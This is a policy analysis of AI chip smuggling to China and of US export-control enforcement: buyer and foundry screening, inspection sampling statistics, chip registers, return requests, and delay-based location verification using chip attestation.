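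Financial incentives can also weaken screening. Sales staff can earn bonuses on a suspicious order, as two Super Micro employees in Taiwan allegedly did. A compliance officer who blocks the order loses the company revenue this quarter to avoid a penalty that might come years later.

The law does not fully remove the incentive to avoid asking questions, because a seller who sees no red flags generally has no duty to look for them. Suppose two resellers compete for an order of 500 servers. One asks to see the buyer's power contract, gets a vague answer and has a red flag to resolve before it can ship. The other accepts a signed end-use statement and wins the sale. If nothing else looked wrong, it has a reasonable legal defence.

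BIS has narrowed this gap by treating some missing answers as suspicious. Under the 2025 guidance, a data centre that "does not or cannot" confirm its capacity is a red flag, arguably even if the exporter never asked. Similarly, if a data centre that rents out computing power will not provide enough information about its tenants, the November 2026 rule requires the exporter to resolve that before going ahead, according to National Law Review. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) also makes licences for H200s in China depend on the recipient screening remote users.

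Banks could be another check on the buyer. MassPoint PLLC reports that BIS has told banks not to rely on a customer's assurances when they have reason to think these are false. In several of the alleged schemes, the payments looked more unusual than the paperwork. In the Lui case, for example, shipping companies allegedly paid for the goods. A bank might notice such payments even if the server builder saw only a familiar American customer.

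### The dies that reached Huawei

Front companies can fool foundries as well as server dealers, because the company that orders the dies may not be the one that will use them.

Huawei appears to have exploited this at TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies reached Huawei for its Ascend AI chips, in violation of the export controls. They write that Huawei has used shell companies to get access to TSMC. According to Grunewald and Fist, TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and US authorities were investigating TSMC's role the following year.

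Deception at one foundry may have given China more computing power than all the smuggled Nvidia chips combined. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies and has roughly 0.8 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 2.9 million dies would provide nearly 1.2 million H100e if every die ended up in a working 910C. Packaging spoils some dies, so the true figure is lower. Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues say the stockpile of dies supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC, China's leading foundry, increased its own production.

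BIS's January 2025 foundry due diligence rule requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. They involve a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer, meaning one that meets set criteria. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports with KYC information on certain designers.

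Unlike a server dealer, a foundry can examine the chip's design. One of BIS's red flags concerns chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, made for companies headquartered in Macau or the D:5 countries. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. For the H100, about 98 million transistors per square millimetre times 814 square millimetres gives 80 billion. A customer can lie about who it works for, but it would have trouble hiding a die that large. It could still split a design between foundries, because each foundry has to count only the parts it makes.

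In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline in the rule from 13 April to 31 December. The November rule then tightened the requirements. Morrison Foerster report that foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), transferring these designers' advanced chips anywhere in the world requires a licence, and only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain listed countries can count as authorized. Israel is not listed, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

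This should make it much harder for an unknown company to order AI chips from TSMC. It may be less effective against a front company that meets the criteria on paper and is based in Taiwan or another accepted country. In September 2025, after the first version of the rule, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and data-centre processors made at TSMC. Still, BIS has a far easier job with foundries than with resellers, since only a few foundries can make such chips.

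### Rewards for people who know

An employee may know that a customer is fake even when its documents are perfect. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay employees who report this, as the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), already pays whistleblowers. SEC whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalty in their case. They have received more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of about $7 billion to $22 billion.

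In April 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan bill to create a similar programme for export violations. Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act allows when someone defrauds the government. They expect both measures to pay for themselves through additional penalties.

A whistleblower's reward could be far larger than a sales bonus. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. Under the SEC's terms, a whistleblower would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty, at least 200 times what either of the Taiwanese employees allegedly earned. Conspirators would also have to worry that any colleague could get rich by reporting the scheme.

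But the reward depends on somebody paying the penalty. Penalties are easier to collect from a large company with assets in the United States than from a shell company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets, or a reseller beyond the reach of American courts. Rewards are therefore most likely to produce tips about server builders and big distributors. To get tips about small foreign firms, BIS would probably need money to pay informants directly.

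### What happens after the sale

Exporters screen buyers before delivery, but a chip can work for years afterward. Avellar and Grunewald recommend enhanced KYC checks to verify buyers before export, but say these checks cannot serve as continuous monitoring. A buyer may pass every check honestly and decide later to resell. A cloud company that bought a B300 server in April 2026 could have seen similar machines on offer in Shenzhen for more than five times the price by November. Its corporate records in April would not have shown whether it would resell the server.

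Sellers can forbid resale in their contracts, and BIS suggests that customers promise to pass the export rules on to whoever receives the chips next. Such a promise makes it harder for a reseller to claim ignorance, but it doesn't help the original seller detect a resale.

A seller may see the equipment again if it breaks down. BIS tells companies to treat a request for repairs or upgrades as a red flag if they have reason to doubt that a restricted item had the licence it needed. A repair request from Shenzhen should therefore raise questions if the serial number matches a chip sold to a data centre in Bangkok. Smugglers' customers can avoid those questions by going to independent repair shops in China. Gamers Nexus found some of these shops working on banned chips.

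## Can inspections find missing chips?

The most direct way to learn whether delivered chips are still in place is to inspect them in person. An inspector needs to test surprisingly few chips to discover that many are missing. It is harder to get into the building, know which chips should be there and verify that the ones shown are real.

### BIS has few people to send

Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make most of BIS's end-use checks. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had 11 of these officers abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. In July, the head of BIS said it had 25 enforcement officials overseas in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). New hires may explain some of the difference, since Congress had recently given BIS more money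 for enforcement, but Kessler may also have counted a wider group.

BIS has asked Congress for a much larger budget. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's total funding | about $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Posts in the enforcement unit | no figure | 299 | 669 |
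| Officers abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 11 (February), 25 (July) | 65 |

Peters, the head of export enforcement, gave the 2025 total at the February hearing. The other two totals are from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit's funding for 2025 is from Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and the later figures are from Kessler. The count of 12 officers is from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

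BIS would also have to hire and keep the staff. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren wrote that the whole Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff, and asked how many had left BIS. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers abroad made about 88 percent of the checks, so a dozen officers would have averaged 135 each, or two to three a week. The total covers every kind of controlled good, and the report gives no separate number for AI chips. If a tenth of the checks concerned chips, that would be about 180 visits a year worldwide.

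The places where smugglers reroute chips may get even less attention. Kit Conklin, an executive at the risk-management company Exiger, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia.

BIS also orders few checks and has trouble following up on them. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. The auditors reviewed 642 such checks from a five-year period and found 99 still open in BIS's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Another 13 had unsatisfactory results, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on BIS's internal watch list.

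BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, because the case system does not alert them to overdue checks. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. The audit covers goods of all kinds declared for China, while smuggled AI chips are usually declared for users elsewhere. The audit is therefore better evidence of poor follow-up than of how often BIS looks for missing chips.

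Choosing which sites to inspect is another problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, describes staff searching millions of shipping records by hand and tracking suspicious ones in spreadsheets. One specialist looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the agency's main guide to selecting targets.

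### Why a few chips are enough

Suppose a share p of a buyer's chips is missing, and an inspector picks one serial number at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that the buyer can produce it is 1 − p. The chance that the buyer can produce all of n chips picked this way is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share missing | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance of finding a gap with 20 chips |
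|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 37% (Megaspeed's reported shortfall) | 7 | more than 99.9% |

The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on how many the buyer owns. If 37 percent are missing, an inspector who asks to see seven chips at random will probably find at least one missing, whether the buyer has 1,000 chips or the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly imported. One officer could check seven chips in a single visit, so the number of sites limits inspections more than the number of chips does.

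Random checks would also make large-scale diversion harder to organise. A smuggler who takes only 1 percent of each site's chips has a good chance of escaping detection in a 20-chip inspection, but to divert 50,000 chips at that rate, the smuggler would need the cooperation of data centres holding five million.

The formula gives only the chance of detecting that some chips are missing. Accurately estimating how many are missing takes a much larger sample, such as the 1,000 chips suggested earlier for estimating total smuggling.

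Inspectors also have to select chips individually from the whole stock, rather than read all eight serial numbers in each server they open. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so if one chip is there, the other seven probably are too. Reading 304 serial numbers in 38 servers would therefore be little better than checking 38 chips. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it.

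A missing chip may have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent were replaced each year because of faults. If an owner forgot to report a year of such replacements, an inspector sampling 299 chips would have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch, even if none had been stolen. With a sample of seven, the chance would be 3 percent. One missing serial number is therefore a reason to ask for repair records, but three missing out of seven would be much harder to explain.

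### A list of what should be there

To choose chips at random, inspectors need a complete list of the serial numbers of the buyer's chips. If the list comes from the buyer on the day of the visit, the buyer can leave out any chips it no longer has.

BIS has no such list for most foreign data centres. The exceptions are those with Data Center Validated End User status, a special BIS approval that requires them to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require other buyers to keep inventory records too.

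They also propose a central register in which BIS would record the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. The idea builds on a 2023 CNAS paper by Fist and Grunewald, who proposed combining a chip register with random checks. The two later drafted a rule requiring owners to report large transfers, which could help keep the register current. BIS would still depend on foreign resellers and governments for information about later owners.

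A register would be useful even without inspections, because BIS could compare one company's report with another's. If a distributor in Singapore reported selling 400 chips to a data centre that had registered only 250, BIS would know to ask both companies about the other 150.

An inspector without a register can still catch crude fraud. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a building plainly too small for the chips that are supposed to be inside. In most other cases, an inspector who sees 600 working servers cannot tell whether there should be 1,000.

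### Surprise, and proof that the chips are real

Owners also must not know in advance which chips will be sampled. BIS staff notify foreign governments, companies or both before an end-use check, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used the time before one check to prepare replica servers. Knowing the date is less useful to a cheat if inspectors name the serial numbers only after they arrive. An owner who has the numbers a week earlier can borrow back those chips and leave the rest in China.

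Replicas also defeat the method, because the formula assumes that an inspector can tell when a chip is missing. Suppose 37 percent of the chips are gone, but convincing replicas stand in for 95 percent of those. Less than 2 percent then appear to be missing, and the chance that seven requests reveal a missing chip falls from 96 percent to 12 percent. A 95 percent chance would take about 160 requests. If replicas stood in for every missing chip, no number of requests would be enough.

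The alleged Super Micro replicas did not work, so switching them on would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment is running and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Inspectors should also check the people who meet them against a list of names submitted in advance, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm.

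Someone determined to cheat could put the right label on a cheaper working chip. Attestation would expose the swap, because it requires a chip to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen and then asking powered-on chips to attest. An inspector with limited time could check only the seven or 29 chips in the sample this way. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if someone extracted the key from a genuine chip, another device could use it to give the same answers.

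Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were on one day. The broker's order for 2,400 H100s mentioned earlier was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. Repeated visits at irregular intervals would make it riskier to move chips after an inspection, but BIS would need more officers or outside auditors for these visits.

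### Cameras, video tours and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe three alternatives that need less travel. They compare the costs without giving dollar figures, so it is unclear how much BIS would save.

Fixed cameras come closest to continuous inspection. The data centre pays once to install them, and officials or auditors can then watch from elsewhere. Each camera has a digital certificate that shows which device recorded the footage, and is in view of another camera so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. Avellar and Grunewald would ideally use the type of camera that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses, but it is not sold commercially.

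The main worry is that someone could use software to replace the live picture with a synthetic one of a full server room. Laser scanners that detect movement around the racks could guard against this, since a cheat would have to fake two independent systems at once. But footage of a rack doesn't show whether the machines inside are genuine, so this method is also vulnerable to replicas.

A video walkthrough requires only a suitable camera and an employee at the site to carry it. An auditor directs the employee over a live link, perhaps asking to see a particular serial number in the fourth rack on the left or telling the employee to hold up a code. Unexpected requests make it harder to use a recording or generate false video in time. The auditor still cannot handle the equipment and must rely on employees of the company under suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods "medium",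 below in-person visits.

They give random return requests a "high" rating. BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and order the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would have to use a company such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, whose records help show where the parcel was sent from. The short deadline is meant to leave too little time to bring a chip back from China.

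Data centres already have procedures for replacing faulty chips, and Avellar and Grunewald think that return requests would add little to that work. Their argument is more convincing for large owners. At the supercomputing centre's rate, a company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 29 requests would add about 6 percent. A company with 1,000 chips would replace only four or five a year, and sending away 29 could seriously disrupt its work. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve, but it would have to buy those chips first.

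Embassies would need secure storage, a procedure for receiving chips and staff who could recognise a fake. Testing each chip's key at the embassy would detect replicas and swapped labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

A returned chip shows only that it was probably in the right country. It could have come from another company's data centre across town. A smuggler who expected requests might also keep some chips near an airport in southern China, about four hours by air from Singapore. It would be difficult to get several named chips out of running servers, through two customs services and into a local courier's system within 24 hours, but a well-organised group would have a better chance with 48. A 24-hour deadline is therefore safer if honest owners can meet it.

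### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Arms inspectors have already used some of these tools. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands.

The best-known failure of nuclear inspection was also in Iraq. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on checking the facilities governments had declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that this mechanical approach contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, using a much wider range of information.

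Similarly, random sampling of chips cannot reveal chips that were never registered, because it only tests whether registered chips are at their recorded locations. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei would not have appeared in a register of Nvidia exports. The first Gatekeeper order would not have appeared either, because Lenovo thought it was selling to a user in the United States. To include such orders, a register would also need to cover domestic sales.

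Nearly all the best AI chips start in a few known factories, which makes them easier to track than Iraq's secret programme. If the register began there, inspectors could detect a diversion when a chip was missing from its declared address, without having to find where it went. For a future treaty on AI, Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend recording chips at a known starting point, such as the factory, and monitoring them from then on, because secret data centres may be difficult to find and many small ones could train a model together.

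Inspections based on a chip register only work if few chips go missing before monitoring begins. Hundreds of thousands may already be in China, and a new register would not help locate them.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss proposals to verify what chips have been doing, citing 2023 work by Shavit. A data centre would keep records of its computations, and a verifier would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. This could expose a forbidden training run on chips that had never moved. The verifier would need access to the company's code and data, or a secure facility that both sides trusted. Checking a serial number and a working key is a much less intrusive way to find smuggled hardware.

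### Whose permission is needed?

BIS has no right to enter foreign data centres comparable to that of IAEA inspectors, who work under agreements that the inspected countries have signed. BIS normally arranges checks with the host government and the US embassy. If the company refuses to cooperate or the US officer cannot see the goods, BIS marks the check "unverified".

In checks related to Russia and Belarus, inspectors failed to reach a conclusion more than twice as often as they found a problem. Of the 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 94 were unverified and 38 found signs of a violation, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The unverified checks include businesses that officers could not find, so they are not all refusals.

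The Chinese government can delay inspections. At the February hearing, lawmakers asked Peters about long waits for checks in China. He said he was not aware of any long blockages, but accepted that making BIS wait a year would be unreasonable. A year's warning would give an owner ample time to prepare. For finding smuggled AI chips, however, checks in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand matter more, because the missing chips are often supposed to be in those countries.

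Return requests don't require inspectors to enter a building, but a foreign government may not like the United States ordering companies on its territory to bring their property to an American embassy. BIS would probably need that government's agreement, or at least its tolerance, before making such requests routine.

BIS has the best chance of getting a buyer to consent to inspections before the sale. It can make them a condition of an export licence, which more sales to Southeast Asia have needed since November 2026. A buyer could agree in advance to keep an inventory, admit inspectors at short notice and return chips on request. If the buyer later refused, BIS would have evidence of a broken licence and would not need to prove where the chips had gone.

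BIS can also penalize a company for refusing an inspection by adding it to the Unverified List, which makes future purchases harder. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but a front company set up to make one large purchase has little reason to care.

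## Can a chip's location be verified remotely?

Timing how quickly a chip responds to a signal can show that it is near a known place, without anyone visiting the building. The method is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. It works only if the chip is running and connected to the internet, and it fails if someone copies a secret key from inside the chip.

### Timing a reply

Delay-based location verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. The chip identifies itself by attestation, the secret-key check that inspectors could also use. The manufacturer gives every chip a different key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce one. A test has four steps:

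1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature stops another device from answering in the chip's place, and the new number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The server can do all the timing, so the chip does not need a reliable clock, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

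Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone. A technical outline with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that an ordinary processor in the same machine handles the messages. That processor must never obtain a copy of the key, or it could answer the messages without the chip.

The distance calculation depends only on the speed of light. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km:

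greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Someone hiding a chip's location might use a radio or laser link, which carries signals faster than fibre. The strictest version of the test therefore assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no technology can exceed. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

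### A chip in Johor and a chip in Shenzhen

Suppose a company registers a chip at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore tests whether it is there. The distances below are approximate. The reply times are assumptions, set above the physical minimum because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

| Where the chip really is | Distance from the server | Fastest possible reply through fibre | Assumed reply time | Greatest distance, fibre | Greatest distance, vacuum |
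|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |
| Johor, on a congested network | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

The two-millisecond reply proves the chip is not in Shenzhen. It also rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Even in a vacuum, light would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

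A 40-millisecond reply is very weak evidence of where a chip is. The chip could be in Shenzhen, Bangkok or Kolkata, or in Johor behind a busy network. Real delays can be far more misleading. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, a chip with either delay could be anywhere on Earth.

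A regulator would therefore ask the owner for one quick reply and treat a slow one as a reason to investigate. IAPS illustrates this with real internet timings to Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the sender within 933 km of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the sender within 4,848 km, so the chip could be inside or outside China.

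More servers can narrow the area. Each reply places the chip inside a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, got a reply from the Johor chip in 3 milliseconds, the fibre limit would place the chip within 300 km of that city. The overlap would include much of Johor but exclude central Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam. Under the vacuum limit, the second circle would have a radius of 450 km and exclude neither.

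Keeping chips out of China does not usually require that much precision. Malaysia is so far from China that one nearby server may be enough. Taiwan is harder because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A server on Taiwan's west coast would need a reply from the chip in less than 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, or 0.9 milliseconds under the vacuum limit. Sites that close to China would need landmark servers in the same city.

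### How accurate are the estimates?

The physical limit is reliable but loose, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, data travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart.

Researchers get a tighter estimate of a chip's location by calibrating the servers. Before testing a chip, the servers time signals to one another over known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on the local network. Each server then sends the chip about 20 signals and uses the fastest reply, because congestion can only make replies slower.

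The calibration method that the unsigned outline recommends sets a limit that about 95 percent of the measurements fall within. A calibrated estimate can locate a chip more closely than the speed of light alone, but it is no longer a proof, because some measurements fall outside the limit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline, reports that Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 computers. It also reports that Sheng and colleagues (2024) reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites work by Ma and colleagues (2023) that brought the median error below 10 km where landmarks were very well placed.

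These studies located ordinary computers, and a median error does not show how large the worst errors were. Networks in Southeast Asia may also behave differently from those in Europe or the United States. With an error of 100 km, a chip in Johor could still be distinguished from one in Shenzhen, but not from one in Singapore.

### Why not use satellite positioning?

Satellite positioning is much more precise than delay-based methods, with typical errors of 3 to 100 metres rather than 10 to 1,000 km, according to IAPS. A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, and the chip would then report that position to a server.

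The server has no independent way to check the location a chip reports. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so a dishonest operator can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the deception. Satellite signals also often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which a receiver can verify as genuine. The unsigned outline suggests using these near borders, where timing is least precise. Owners would have to install antennas, though, and a rooftop antenna in Johor would show only its own location, so someone would still have to confirm that the chip was in the same building.

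Internet addresses are even easier to fake. A virtual private network, which sends traffic through another computer, can make a machine in one country appear to be in another. The same trick usually works against a cheater in a timing test, because the detour slows the reply.

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares options for tracking chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that the strongest feasible approach is a central timing system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. CSET considers timing more robust than other electronic ways of locating chips, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or inspections by mail. Timing is also cheaper than in-person visits and easier to extend to more chips.

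Avellar and Grunewald also rate the timing method "high", but they give the same rating to in-person inspections and to asking owners to send selected chips to an embassy. They therefore disagree with CSET more about mailed chips than about timing. Mailing a chip takes it out of service for days, while a timing test takes less than a second and the server can repeat it every day.

### The H100 prototype, Nvidia's software and the costs

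Engineers have already made the basic method work on an existing chip, Nvidia's H100, in a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary". According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, so a government might be able to rent landmark servers instead of building them. Neither account gives the number of chips tested, the distances or the errors, so the prototype doesn't show that the method would be reliable across thousands of data centres.

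In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that helps customers manage large numbers of chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's own servers. The feature will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips.

Nvidia's work matters because the company can update its own chips and already has the keys needed to recognise them. Its software could help an honest cloud company reassure a supplier, but customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could leave it out. Unless a seller or regulator requires the test, not having the software doesn't show that a customer is smuggling chips.

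The cost estimates differ mainly in how many servers they assume. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each, according to Transformer.

The 2024 IAPS paper, which was more optimistic, estimated that a few dozen servers at most would be enough, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It tentatively put the cost at $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years.

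Even at $12.5 million a year, the system would cost only $12.50 per chip annually if it covered a million chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars. CSET still describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The firmware and server figures also exclude the cost of investigating failed tests.

### Could someone steal the key?

A stolen key would defeat a timing test, just as it would defeat an inspector's check. A decoy device in Johor could use the key to sign the random number and reply within two milliseconds while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for remote location checks.

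Nvidia documents show that the key is on the silicon itself, according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), he describes the key as very small and difficult to remove. A thief would need highly specialised tools and would have to extract each chip's key separately, unless a flaw affected all the chips.

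A well-funded organisation might still be able to defeat attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a stored key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the security system behind attestation to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead.

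One test makes parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, someone would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A server would later have the chip repeat the race with one of those seeds, using each seed only once so that a cheat couldn't reuse a stored answer.

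Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and 100 percent of the time when they took the better match from two runs (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent).

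Picking the right chip from 24 is much easier than picking from a million, and a larger system would probably need more runs. Tee and Happel have not shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport, temperature changes or years of use. It is also unclear whether someone could cheat by simulating the chip on other hardware.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for now. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. Someone who sped up the run by 1 percent would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A fingerprint could still help an inspector identify a genuine chip in person, but a remote test would need a much shorter run or one that nobody could speed up.

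Recording the fingerprints would be less of a problem. A monthly test for five years would need 60 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, the recording would take about 23 minutes per chip. But chips already sold would have no such record unless someone got access to them again.

### Relays, false delays and compromised servers

A cheater without the chip's signing key could use a relay in Johor to forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen. The signature would be genuine, but the signal would have to travel to China and back, so the reply would miss a tight time limit.

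The time limit for a chip's reply has to be tight because some private lines are faster than the public internet. If a regulator allows for ordinary internet delays, an owner with a faster line could keep a chip farther away than claimed and still pass. Basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum removes that advantage, but chips that are where their owners say they are may then fail because their connections are too slow. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Placing servers closer to the chips would reduce these failures but cost more.

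A cruder trick is to delay the chip's reply. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Such delays seriously weaken a system that tries to estimate a chip's exact position, but they don't help a smuggler who must show that a chip is close to Singapore, because a delay only makes the chip fail the test. AI Frontiers adds that a reply slow enough to have come from anywhere in half the world would look suspicious.

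Attackers could also target the landmark servers. Jiang and colleagues (2021), whose work IAPS describes, shifted an estimated location by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the servers. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping servers out of countries whose governments might interfere with them, using calculations that still work when a few servers give false times, and limiting each server to the software it needs for the test.

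The servers' operator has to be trustworthy too. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run them, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has the technical knowledge to run them, but it could lose a customer if a chip failed the test.

### Chips that do not answer

Avellar and Grunewald note that landmark-based verification becomes useful only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Many of the alleged smuggling schemes moved servers at that stage.

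Requiring every new chip to report from its declared data centre within 30 days of delivery would partly close this gap. The servers in the Taiwanese case would have missed that deadline if, as prosecutors say, the declared machine room did not exist. The alleged Super Micro replicas could not have signed a report either.

The deadline would have come too late for some of the Super Micro servers, since hundreds of millions of dollars' worth allegedly reached China within a few weeks. But the missing replies could have stopped the next delivery to the same buyer.

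Officials would need a register of chips, as inspectors do, to know which replies were missing. Owners would have to report when they switched chips off, sold them or sent them for repair. They would also have to adjust their firewalls, which usually block signals from unknown computers. The test does not reveal what the chip is computing, so owners could not easily refuse it on the grounds that they were protecting customers' data.

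The H100 has suitable security features for location verification, but the older A100 lacks the full attestation system that Nvidia introduced with the H100. Owners of chips already in China also have no reason to install new firmware. If a smuggled chip is not on the register, officials learn nothing when it fails to respond. Location verification could therefore do little to help officials count the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought to China by the end of 2025.

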